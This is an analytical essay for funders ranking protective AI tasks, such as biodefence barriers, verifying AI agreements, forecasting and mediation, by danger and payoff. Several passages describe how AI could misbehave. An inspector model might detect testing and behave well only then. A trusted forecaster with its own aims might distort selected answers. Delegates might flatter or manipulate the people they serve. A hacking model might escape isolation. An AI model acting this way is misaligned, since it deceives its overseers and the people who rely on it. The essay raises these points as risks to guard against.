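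Snyder-Beattie agrees that attack is far cheaper than defence in biology, but argues that defence can still succeed if people are willing to pay for it. Whatever a pathogen is made of, it has to enter a body to do harm, and physical barriers can stop it. Defenders using barriers don't have to predict which of the 1,500 known pathogens an attacker will choose, so the attacker largely loses the advantage of having many options. People can also stockpile barriers before an attack, which reduces the attacker's advantage in speed.

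Snyder-Beattie's favourite example is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. A good one lets through about 1% of particles. If it also filters the air the wearer breathes out, about one particle in 10,000 gets from one wearer to another, which he thinks would stop even measles. The masks cost roughly $20 to $80, work for about six months in clean conditions before the filters need replacing, and last more than ten years in storage. *The four pillars* estimates that a stockpile of 30 million for essential American workers would cost less than $500 million.

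Indoor air needs treatment too, because people have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. Filters, certain kinds of ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours could help. Patel and colleagues recommend that vital workplaces have enough equipment to clean the air as much as replacing it two and a half times an hour would.

Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defences are plausible even against very severe attacks. But they combined a near-worst-case pathogen with a near-best-case response, in which officials act quickly and most of the public complies. Compliance matters a lot because a mask that would cut exposure by a factor of 100 cuts it by a factor of only about nine if the wearer takes it off for a tenth of the time they are exposed. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be far more careful if infection means almost certain death, which seems right for the very worst diseases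 but is less reassuring for one that kills 2% of those it infects.

Other pathogens might persist in soil and dust. The most extreme example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. People would then need sealed buildings with filtered air as well as masks, and Snyder-Beattie is less confident that ordinary respirators would be enough outdoors.

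His reply convincingly answers the claim that biology is hopeless for defenders, but not the broader objection, since masks don't help against an AI that seizes power by other means. Barriers also help mainly after an attack has begun. They might save civilisation but still not prevent a million deaths, so they reduce existential risk more than the number of catastrophes. Snyder-Beattie himself sees them as a stopgap until medicines arrive.

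A funder can support a particular task without settling this argument, because a defence can be worth building even if it isn't enough by itself. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration might avoid some risks, and mention monitoring DNA synthesis as a measure that could help at little cost.

### Checking that defenders gain

Moulange thinks that people who talk about defensive acceleration rarely finish the job, and he divides it into three steps:

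1. Choose an area that matters for security, and identify the technologies in it that are likely to favour defence.
2. Develop some of those technologies sooner, faster or further than the ones that favour attack or help both sides equally. He recommends Matheny's questions for telling them apart.
3. Make sure that defenders actually become better at their work.

Moulange considers the third step the most neglected. Researchers often announce that a new tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers want it, can get it to run, or would find it better than what they already use. He wants tool developers to check for demand, give defenders early versions to practise with, and measure the improvement. Researchers already run randomised trials to see how much AI helps students with laboratory biology, and he asks why nobody does the same for professional defenders.

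In a simple version of such a trial, half of a group of outbreak analysts would use an AI tool, the other half would keep their usual software, and both halves would search the same data for simulated outbreaks. The organisers would compare how quickly each half raised a correct alarm and how many false alarms it raised.

Some defenders now have better access to AI than when Moulange was writing. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would pay for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, in defensive projects. This is a form of differential access, though eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get the model since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Access completes only part of Moulange's third step. The programme will meet his standard when somebody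 shows that the developers it supports detect outbreaks sooner or produce treatments faster because of it.

### Scoring the five tasks

The danger scores run from 0 to 4, as before, and are rough judgements.

| Task | Added misuse | Harmful action by the AI | Strategic payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | 0 with restricted access, 1 if anyone can test sequences | 1, or 2 if AI approves orders alone | High if the law covers nearly all suppliers, moderate otherwise |
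| Detecting outbreaks | 0 | 1 | High with a response plan, low without one |
| Tracing pathogens | 0 with restricted access, 1 if public | 1 if people confirm the result | Moderate, mainly against states |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | 1 for vetted users, 2 or more if public | 2 | Moderate until trials and manufacturing speed up |
| Improving respirators and indoor air | 0 | 0 | High for the equipment, low for AI's contribution |

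Drug design has the highest danger scores because it needs a model that understands how to change living things. How much it adds to the risk of misuse depends on how far the model surpasses public ones. Its score for harmful action assumes that people run the experiments; an AI that could order materials and operate a laboratory by itself would deserve at least a 3.

Drug design may also attract enough money without charity when the drug has a commercial market. The case for subsidy is stronger for treatments that nobody expects to sell. Moulange mentions a tuberculosis vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing, then largely set aside in favour of a shingles vaccine using the same technology.

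Respirators may be the best investment in biological defence, but they fit awkwardly in a ranking of AI tasks because AI would add little to the protection they give. Governments neglect them, and *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* describes how the American system for buying emergency countermeasures has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines, usually one product per disease. Respirators mostly need buyers and warehouses, though AI might make them slightly cheaper or plan deliveries.

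One AI project in this area looks useful. *The four pillars* proposes a guidebook or AI assistant that could teach randomly chosen people to turn an ordinary building into a clean shelter within two weeks, using materials they have or can get from a stockpile. The aim is to cut the pathogens inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and the work might cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Existing models could probably explain the steps. It would be harder to find out whether the shelters work, which requires building some and measuring the air.

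## Verifying agreements, forecasting and negotiation

An agreement to limit AI development could lower the risk from every developer at once. But a government that holds back while its rival carries on in secret may end up worse off, so few would sign without verification. Forecasting and negotiation tools would help earlier, when leaders decide whether they need an agreement and what to put in it.

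### What inspectors would check

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such an agreement in detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their main rule limits how much computation goes into training a model. They count it in FLOP, which are basic arithmetic operations:

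- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the lower limit quite easily, but not the upper one.

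This protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a developer four years from now could do with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. This is probably its hardest rule to check, because a researcher can work on an idea without many chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor them.

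Chips are easier to watch. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons to focus on them: the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing power, and computing on that scale is detectable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions. The table adds examples of how people could answer each one with and without advanced AI.

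| Question | Methods without advanced AI | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone hidden a large cluster of chips? | Customs records, power use, satellite images, whistleblowers | Search images and records for suspicious sites |
| Do known data centres do undeclared work? | Power meters, cameras, devices that record traffic between chips | Compare very large logs with the declarations |
| Are the declarations true? | Repeating part of the computation | Look for data or code that someone designed to fool the check |
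| Does the declared work obey the rules? | Fixed tests | Invent follow-up tests when a result looks odd |

A cheater has to beat only one of these checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation with each of three checks and a 30% chance with the fourth, a sensible cheater will target the fourth, so the whole system catches about 30% of violations. An AI tool that raises one of the stronger checks to 99% would not improve that rate. A funder should find out which check is weakest before paying for any tool.

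### Which steps need AI

Much of the work of verifying agreements needs people and ordinary equipment. The forum post *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists customs data, unusual power consumption and large financial transactions among the signs one country can look for without another's consent. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work could start soonest, since they need little new technology.

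These methods depend on many people knowing about a violation. OpenAI's public credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and Google's for Gemini list 1,254. If 300 people know about an illegal project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18%. Automating AI research could therefore weaken one of the cheapest ways to verify an agreement about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse illegal work and report it. People could remove that training, but they would then know about the violation too.

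AI can read satellite images much faster than people can, but a state can put a data centre underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of building, so Baker and colleagues treat images only as a supplement. AI would be more useful for combining weak clues, such as a warehouse that uses far too much electricity and belongs to a company that imports cooling equipment. Human inspectors could then visit the site.

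AI could make a bigger difference to inspection itself. An AI company's models and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and an inspector who sees them might pass them on. At Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this:

1. As a data centre works, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short codes that match a piece of data without revealing it.
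2. The owner later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. If the codes match, the owner hasn't changed anything.
3. Software in the neutral data centre tests whether the work obeyed the rules.
4. The verdict leaves the building, and the system deletes the sensitive data.

Most of this is cryptography and physical security. AI becomes useful in the third step, where Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of examiner. Fixed tests are predictable, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can change their approach when something looks wrong, but nobody can erase their memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider isolating human inspectors for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. An AI auditor could adapt as a person does, and its operators could then wipe its memory.

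In 2025, Baker and colleagues weren't sure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Agents have improved a lot since then, so capability is probably the smaller worry now. It is still hard to know how reliable an agent would be against a government trying to fool it.

AI could also help engineers design sensors and secure chips, look for weaknesses in them, and prove parts of the designs correct. Making and installing the hardware would still be slow. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean millions of devices. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread.

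### Modest skill and high trust

An AI inspector would read files, compare them with declarations and ask for whatever seems missing. A good human auditor with some programming experience could do most of this, so the required capability is probably modest. The difficulty is convincing both sides that the inspector is neither biased nor compromised.

If an American company builds the AI that inspects compliance with a US-China agreement, Chinese officials might fear that it will exaggerate Chinese violations, overlook American ones, or send Chinese secrets to the United States. Letting them examine the model's weights wouldn't resolve these fears, because nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its weights. Rival states therefore face a version of the alignment problem before they can hand inspection over to AI. Progress in detecting hidden aims would also make verification easier.

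Part of the problem has simpler remedies. Each side could bring its own AI inspector to the neutral data centre, and the system could let each inspector send out only "pass" or "fail". A corrupt inspector could still lie, but it could hardly steal a model by sending out one-word verdicts. If the two inspectors disagreed, human assessors could step in.

People would need to check accusations in any case. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 1% of innocent sites. If 20 of 1,000 sites are cheating, the inspector will correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than a third of the accusations will be false. That error rate is tolerable if accusations lead to a closer look, but not if they lead to sanctions.

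The inspector's ability to detect fakes could be dangerous. A cheating state might show it convincing fake records, so Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a prototype that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. A model that was good at this might also notice when its developers were testing it, and behave well only then. The risk is smaller if the inspector runs on an isolated machine and can only give a verdict, and much greater if it can also punish violations by switching off a country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

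### Whether states want an agreement

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, such as chips for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The researchers expect verification for AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

How much all this reduces risk depends on whether powerful states want limits. The best recent evidence is the Paris Call, which came out of a video meeting French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026. Its signers reaffirm a "common responsibility" for building safe AI, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined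 the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

The promises are mostly about openness. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control. The French announcement includes no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

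Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI in September 2026, though France did not sign. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes G7 discussions that year about supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure. Governments seem to want tests and warnings, but these statements are weak evidence that they want limits on training, and the two countries that matter most have not signed even the Paris Call.

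Tools for confidential testing fit current demand better than a treaty inspector does. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research lists certifying the results of model evaluations as one of three verification goals. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot used a security feature of existing chips that Baker and colleagues suspect a determined state could hack.

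How much verification tools reduce risk depends heavily on how likely governments are to want an agreement. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agreement between the United States and China would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that better verification would raise the chance of reaching one from 20% to 50%, but only if both governments want it. The tools would then cut the risk by 0.15 percentage points if there is a 10% chance that both will want an agreement in time, and by 0.6 points if that chance is 40%.

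Better verification tools might also create some of the demand for treaties, since leaders may not ask for one they think nobody could check. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control towards the end of the Cold War. But Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and better verification would not make them more worried.

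The strongest reason to start early is that political demand for an agreement can appear much faster than the equipment to verify it. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 2001 as shocks that led to cooperation relatively quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments might be ready to sign within months but find that the hardware was five years away. Few funders support this work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising kind of verification hardware, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related mechanisms in 2025.

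### Forecasts and the decisions they change

AI is already very good at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was about as small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year earlier.

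Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes a world where people could ask about the future as easily as they search the web, and get answers as good as those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. AI seems to have roughly the skill this requires on questions like those in the contests.

These results are weaker evidence about catastrophes. A forecaster's record comes from questions that are answered soon, while the most important risks may materialize only once. Suppose one AI gives each of 50 disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and another gives each 3%. The first forecast implies an average of 0.5 disasters and the second 1.5. If exactly one happens, nobody can tell which AI was better, although a government might spend three times as much if it believed the second.

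A forecast reduces risk only if someone acts differently because of it. Suppose a regulator will delay a new model if the chance of a serious accident is above 5%. If an AI corrects the estimate from 4% to 8%, the regulator delays the model. Correcting it from 1% to 2% makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't change the decision. If the regulator has no such rule and its director dislikes delays, even the correction to 8% may change nothing.

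Vaintrob's worry about adoption is more serious now that AI forecasts so well. The main shortage may be of institutions that have decided beforehand what they will do when a forecast crosses a given threshold. Getting one ministry to adopt such a rule could do more good than another small improvement in accuracy.

Forecasts could also support an agreement directly. Forethought suggests that if rivals trusted the same AI forecasters, their expectations might move closer together. Two governments that both expected a race to end badly would have more reason to talk. But one mistake in a widely trusted forecaster could mislead everybody at once. A forecaster with aims of its own could be accurate on thousands of ordinary questions and distort its answers only on the few that affected those aims, and its excellent record would make the deception more effective.

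### Mediation and negotiation

There is better evidence that AI can help groups find common ground than that it can help hostile states negotiate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. It collected each person's written opinion, drafted a statement the whole group might support, and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants usually preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. But participants were discussing public policy and had little to gain by lying, unlike a diplomat with a secret bottom line.

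Forethought describes a more ambitious design in which each side has an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator hears private information from both. Suppose one country insists on inspecting at least 60% of its rival's data centres, and the rival would accept up to 70%. If each tells the mediator its true limit, the mediator can propose 65% without revealing either number. But to get a better deal, the rival might claim its limit is 62%, and the first country might claim it needs 64%. The mediator would then find no overlap, and both would lose a deal they wanted.

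Forethought acknowledges that no design can entirely remove the incentive to lie to a mediator. Mathematical results show that a mediator can't always make honesty each party's best strategy unless it gives up many good deals. A realistic aim is to make lying less useful or harder to do well.

Forethought sees two other obstacles, both practical. It thinks that systems secure enough for high-stakes negotiation don't yet exist, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. A flattering delegate might praise a minister's hard line and pass up a good deal. Forethought suggests practising on small matters first, such as the temperature of an office. It also expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, so a charity may be able to contribute more in diplomacy than in business.

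### How coordination tools can do harm

People who want to seize power also have trouble coordinating. An officer who dislikes the government can't safely ask colleagues whether they would join a coup, because one of them might report it. A confidential matching service could ask everyone and reveal the answers only if enough people said yes. The same service might help employees organise against a reckless AI company. Forethought accepts that confidential tools could enable coup plots, crime rings and secret price agreements.

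Tools for making binding commitments have a different danger. A threat is often unconvincing because carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. If a state could hand the decision to act to an AI that nobody could overrule, its threat to shut down a neighbour's power grid would become much more believable. Other states might then build similar systems to protect themselves or make their own demands, and a misunderstanding could lead these systems to carry out threats that no leader wanted carried out. Even a well-meant commitment could do harm if it locked in a bad decision for decades.

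AI mediators and delegates could also manipulate the people they serve. If the developer favoured one side, or the AI had aims of its own, the AI could make a bad deal look fair. An AI adviser that both sides trusted could do more damage than an obviously biased one.

In its later work, Forethought tries to identify designs that favour defenders. It expects little misuse of open facilitation, where everyone can see the process, or of widely available software that looks for ways an organisation's rules could be abused. This software would be dangerous if only a few people had it, since they could exploit the weaknesses instead of fixing them.

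Another Forethought proposal would let oversight bodies use AI to compare an institution's internal records with its public claims. One example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. AI with access to the Post Office's internal records might have shown much sooner that they contradicted its public claims. This design seems especially promising because it makes powerful institutions easier to monitor, whereas a private negotiation tool can have the opposite effect.

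Secrecy is an imperfect test of whether a design is good, though, because a matching service that shares its data widely would make surveillance easier, and one that keeps everything private would make collusion easier. Forethought says it doesn't know how best to resolve this and isn't yet confident which coordination tools are best to build.

Its main reply to critics is that somebody will build these tools anyway, probably with less care. If that is true, speeding up their development deserves less credit. The argument is a better reason to influence who gets access to the tools and what outsiders can see, because early developers may be able to affect both for years.

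### Scoring the tasks

These rough scores use the same 0 to 4 danger scale as before. The misuse scores for coordination tools are especially uncertain, because the company frameworks compared earlier have no separate threshold for helping a small group seize power.

| Task | Added misuse | Harmful action by the AI | Strategic payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching images and records for hidden chips | 0 | 1 | Low alone, moderate as part of a full system |
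| Inspecting confidentially | 1 | 2 if it only reports, 4 if it can shut down data centres | Very high if the United States and China want limits, low otherwise |
| Helping design secure hardware | 1 | 2 | High under the same condition |
| Forecasting | 0 | 1, or 2 if leaders rely on it heavily | Moderate where forecasts trigger action, low elsewhere |
| Open facilitation | 0 | 1 | Low to moderate |
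| Confidential negotiation | 2 | 2 | Possibly high, but little evidence so far |
| Making commitments that nobody can reverse | 3 | 4 | Unknown, and possibly negative |

Searching records and forecasting add no misuse risk because attackers can already get models that do both. Confidential inspection scores 1 because a corrupt inspector might leak secrets. Hardware design also scores 1 because someone who looks for weaknesses in chips learns how to attack them.

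Confidential testing of AI models is a good first project for a verification funder. The companies that signed the Paris Call have already promised more openness about risks, and inspectors could later use much of the same equipment to enforce a stricter agreement. Confidential testing would also give rival governments a chance to attack the system and find its flaws before they have to rely on it.

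## How to combine the two scores into a ranking

A funder with one budget has to compare tasks from different fields, such as detecting outbreaks and proving code correct. The table below illustrates this comparison for ten of the tasks, based on the evidence so far. Another reader could score the same evidence differently.

The danger scores still run from 0 to 4. Payoff now has scores too, with 1 for low, 2 for moderate, 3 for high and 4 for very high. A payoff score below 0 means the task adds risk. The first number in each cell is a best guess for late 2026, and the brackets show a plausible range.

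| Task | Added misuse | Harmful action by the AI | Reason for the danger scores | Payoff | Reason for the payoff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided alignment projects | 0 | 2 (2–3) | Public models can do them; 3 once the methods go into a widely used model | 2 (2–3) | They work on failures people can measure |
| Expert-level alignment research | 1 | 3 | A thief would gain a team of AI researchers | 4 (below 0 to 4) | Very high only if people can check conceptual work |
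| Finding and fixing flaws | 0 (0–1) | 2 (2–3) | Attackers use the same skill; live networks add danger | 2 (2–3) | Repairs lag far behind discoveries |
| Proving small critical programs correct | 0 | 1 | A proof checker rejects bad proofs | 3 (2–3) | Proofs rule out whole classes of error |
| Advising on weight security | 0 | 1 | Staff make the changes | 3 (1–3) | High until open models catch up |
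| Screening DNA orders | 0 (0–1) | 1 (1–2) | Attackers could probe a public tool | 2 (2–3) | Some suppliers don't screen |
| Detecting outbreaks | 0 | 1 | It takes statistics, not pathogen design | 2 (1–3) | Warnings need a response plan |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | 1 (1–3) | 2 | The model must know how to change living things | 2 (1–2) | Trials and manufacturing are slow |
| Inspecting confidentially | 1 | 2 | A corrupt inspector could leak secrets | 2 (1–4) | Very high only if the United States and China want limits |
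| Forecasting | 0 | 1 (1–2) | Leaders might rely on it too heavily | 1 (1–2) | Few institutions act on forecasts |

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also supports the higher danger score for flaw-finding, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) support the one for drug design.

### Dominance

One task dominates another if it is no more dangerous, reduces catastrophic risk at least as much, and is better on at least one score. When there are two danger scores, neither can be higher than the other task's. For example, outbreak detection dominates drug design because it has the same score for risk reduction and lower scores for both kinds of danger. This comparison uses only the order of the scores, so nobody has to decide how much danger a given risk reduction justifies.

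With the best-guess scores, three tasks remain: proving small programs correct, advising on weight security, and expert-level alignment research. The first two have identical scores and dominate the other seven tasks. Expert-level research remains because it is the only task with a payoff of 4.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, says that dominance is rare in practice. It is common here because the scales are coarse, and small changes could undo it. If the law made nearly all suppliers screen DNA orders, screening would tie with the two leaders. If the United States and China both wanted limits on AI, confidential inspection would rise to 4 and dominate expert-level research. Drug design is the only task that loses to proofs whichever values one picks from the ranges.

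Even that is a weak reason to drop drug design. According to the manual, a dominated option can't be the single best choice, but a funder usually pays for several projects. Proofs about software don't help someone infected with an engineered virus. And a charity may be unable to fund the top-ranked task, since only an AI company can secure its own model weights.

### Three rules for choosing

With a danger ceiling, the funder rejects every task above a chosen level and ranks the rest by payoff. The manual recommends this kind of hurdle when good performance elsewhere can't make up for failing it. Suppose the ceiling is 2 for both kinds of danger, and the funder uses the upper end of each range. Four tasks exceed it, but three of them have versions that would pass. The funder could pay for flaw-finding only on isolated copies, and limit new alignment methods to small models and drug-design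 tools to vetted users. The fourth task, expert-level alignment research, has no such version yet.

The ceiling is easy to explain and enforce, but someone has to choose where to set it. It also doesn't account for the danger of doing nothing. If a reckless rival is about to build something worse, a task just above the ceiling might still be the safest option.

Another rule is to choose the task with the highest ratio of payoff to danger, but this fails with scores like these, which only put levels in order. Suppose one task has a payoff of 2 and a danger of 1, while another has 4 and 3. The ratios are 2 and about 1.3, so the first task ranks higher. But the four payoff levels could just as well be numbered 1, 3, 10 and 30, which would change the ratios to 3 and 10 and rank the second task higher. Seven of the ten tasks also have an added misuse score of 0, and dividing by 0 is undefined.

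Multiplying such scores causes the same trouble. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales for size and frequency, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only about 26. (Krisper gives the car's total as about 100 litres, apparently by mistake, but the plane still leaks more.) Tables that combine scores this way are very common in risk management, yet Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

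*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest published example of a ratio rule. Fourteen workshop participants rated the importance of AI security projects, and seven other experts rated the effort each would take. The researchers then divided average importance by effort, and again by the number of existing efforts plus one. A library of security resources ranked first with a score of 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI had the highest importance, 46.89, but scored 0.18.

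Gekker and colleagues saw that ratings from 1 to 5 don't measure real amounts, so they replaced them with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of their scoring guide. This is better than dividing the raw ratings, but the ranking depends heavily on the values chosen. Suppose ten experts all give one project a 4, while seven of them give another project a 3 and the other three give it a 5. The first project has the higher average on the original scale, 4.0 against 3.6. After the replacement, the second has the higher average, 30.7 against 10.

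A ratio can mislead even when both numbers are in real units. A task that removes 0.01 percentage points of risk and adds 0.001 percentage points has a ratio of 10. A task that removes a full point and adds 0.2 has a ratio of 5, but it leaves the world far safer. The ratio is useful mainly when people have agreed on a fixed total of danger and can divide it among many small tasks.

The third rule is to do low-danger tasks first when they make later tasks safer. Better weight security would make it harder to steal an AI that does expert-level alignment research, and proofs about the software that isolates a hacking model would make the model less likely to escape.

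But waiting also adds risk from rivals. Suppose expert-level research carries an 8% chance of disaster now, and a year of preparation would cut this to 4%. Waiting is better if the delay adds two percentage points of risk from rivals, for a total of 6%, but worse if it adds five, for a total of 9%.

This rule suits protective tasks best because their danger scores can change. It works well with a ceiling, which shows when a later task has become safe enough to start. But a funder should name the later task and the score the early work is supposed to lower. Otherwise the funder could use "low danger first" to justify any harmless project.

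### Two readers with different fears

People who disagree about which risk is largest can still agree on what to fund. To check whether they do, the manual suggests running the whole analysis with two sets of weights. The table allows this by dividing payoff into protection against AI takeover and protection against human misuse.

For each kind of risk, a task's result is its payoff score minus its danger score. A reader who fears takeover most multiplies the takeover result by three and adds the misuse result, while one who fears misuse most triples the misuse result and adds the takeover result. Advice on weight security, for example, gets 3 − 1 = 2 for takeover and 3 − 0 = 3 for misuse, so its total is 9 for the first reader and 11 for the second.

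| Task | Payoff against takeover | Payoff against misuse | Place (total) if takeover matters most | Place (total) if misuse matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on weight security | 3 | 3 | 1 (9) | 1 (11) |
| Proving small critical programs correct | 2 | 3 | 2 (6) | 2 (10) |
| Expert-level alignment research | 4 | 1 | 3 (3) | 9 (1) |
| Screening DNA orders | 1 | 2 | 4= (2) | 3= (6) |
| Detecting outbreaks | 1 | 2 | 4= (2) | 3= (6) |
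| Unaided alignment projects | 2 | 1 | 6= (1) | 6= (3) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 1 | 6= (1) | 6= (3) |
| Inspecting confidentially | 2 | 1 | 8 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Finding and fixing flaws | 1 | 2 | 9 (−1) | 5 (5) |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | 1 | 2 | 10 (−2) | 8 (2) |

For a reader who fears misuse, the top two tasks keep their places, expert-level alignment research falls from third to ninth, and flaw-finding rises from ninth to fifth. The two biological detection tasks stay near the top in both rankings.

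These totals assume that every step on every scale is worth the same amount of risk, which the scores alone don't justify. If each step were instead worth three times the one before, expert-level research would rank first for the reader who fears takeover and third for the other reader. Its rank therefore depends on how much each step is worth as well as on the reader, but weight security and proofs stay in the top three for both readers under either assumption.

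Subtracting a full point of payoff for each point of danger may also be too harsh, because a danger score describes what a system could do, and good safeguards make the harm less likely. If danger counted for half as much, unaided alignment projects would rise from joint sixth to fourth for the reader who fears takeover. Confidential inspection could rise further for the same reader, from eighth to joint second, with a takeover payoff of 4.

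### Ranking across many scenarios

A single payoff score hides the fact that a task may be vital in one crisis and useless in another. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a way to keep this information. They adapt a method from defence planning that asks what a government must be able to do across many possible futures, without guessing which future is likeliest. Their items are government capabilities, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, and not jobs for AI. The method has four steps:

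1. Build a varied set of scenarios. Theirs covers loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group, the scenarios differ on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm.
2. List the capabilities, each as an action and a target. They list 65.
3. For each capability in each scenario, answer three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario call for it, could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation, and would the response fail without it? Then rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
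4. Choose a decision rule and count the share of scenarios in which each capability meets it.

One rule, "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis. The other rules favor capabilities with small side effects, with no substitute, or with no substitute in the worst scenarios.

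In a pilot, acting jointly with other countries and getting institutions moving both ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the strict rule, which getting institutions moving met in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%, the highest share. If the rules still broadly agree in a larger study, governments could start on coordination before settling how much risk to accept. But the pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team rated each one itself, at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on the order either.

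The same method could rank protective AI tasks. Forecasting might help a little in seven of eight scenarios but be decisive in none, while confidential inspection might be decisive in one. A rule that rewards broad usefulness would rank forecasting higher, while the strict rule would rank inspection higher. Asking whether the response would fail without a capability is especially useful because it identifies tasks that work only as part of a package. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

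The choice of scenarios gives some risks more weight than others, even if the method leaves out probabilities. An American planning exercise used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and its list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism. A funder could accidentally skew a ranking toward pandemics by including ten pandemic scenarios and only one AI takeover.

### Signs of a bad ranking

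The order may be arbitrary if the ranges are wide. Drawing scores at random from the ranges tests this by showing how often the order changes. If every value is equally likely, proofs have a higher payoff than outbreak detection half the time, tie a third of the time, and lose a sixth of the time, which is a weak but real preference for proofs. The exact place of expert-level alignment research means little, because its payoff runs from below 0 to 4.

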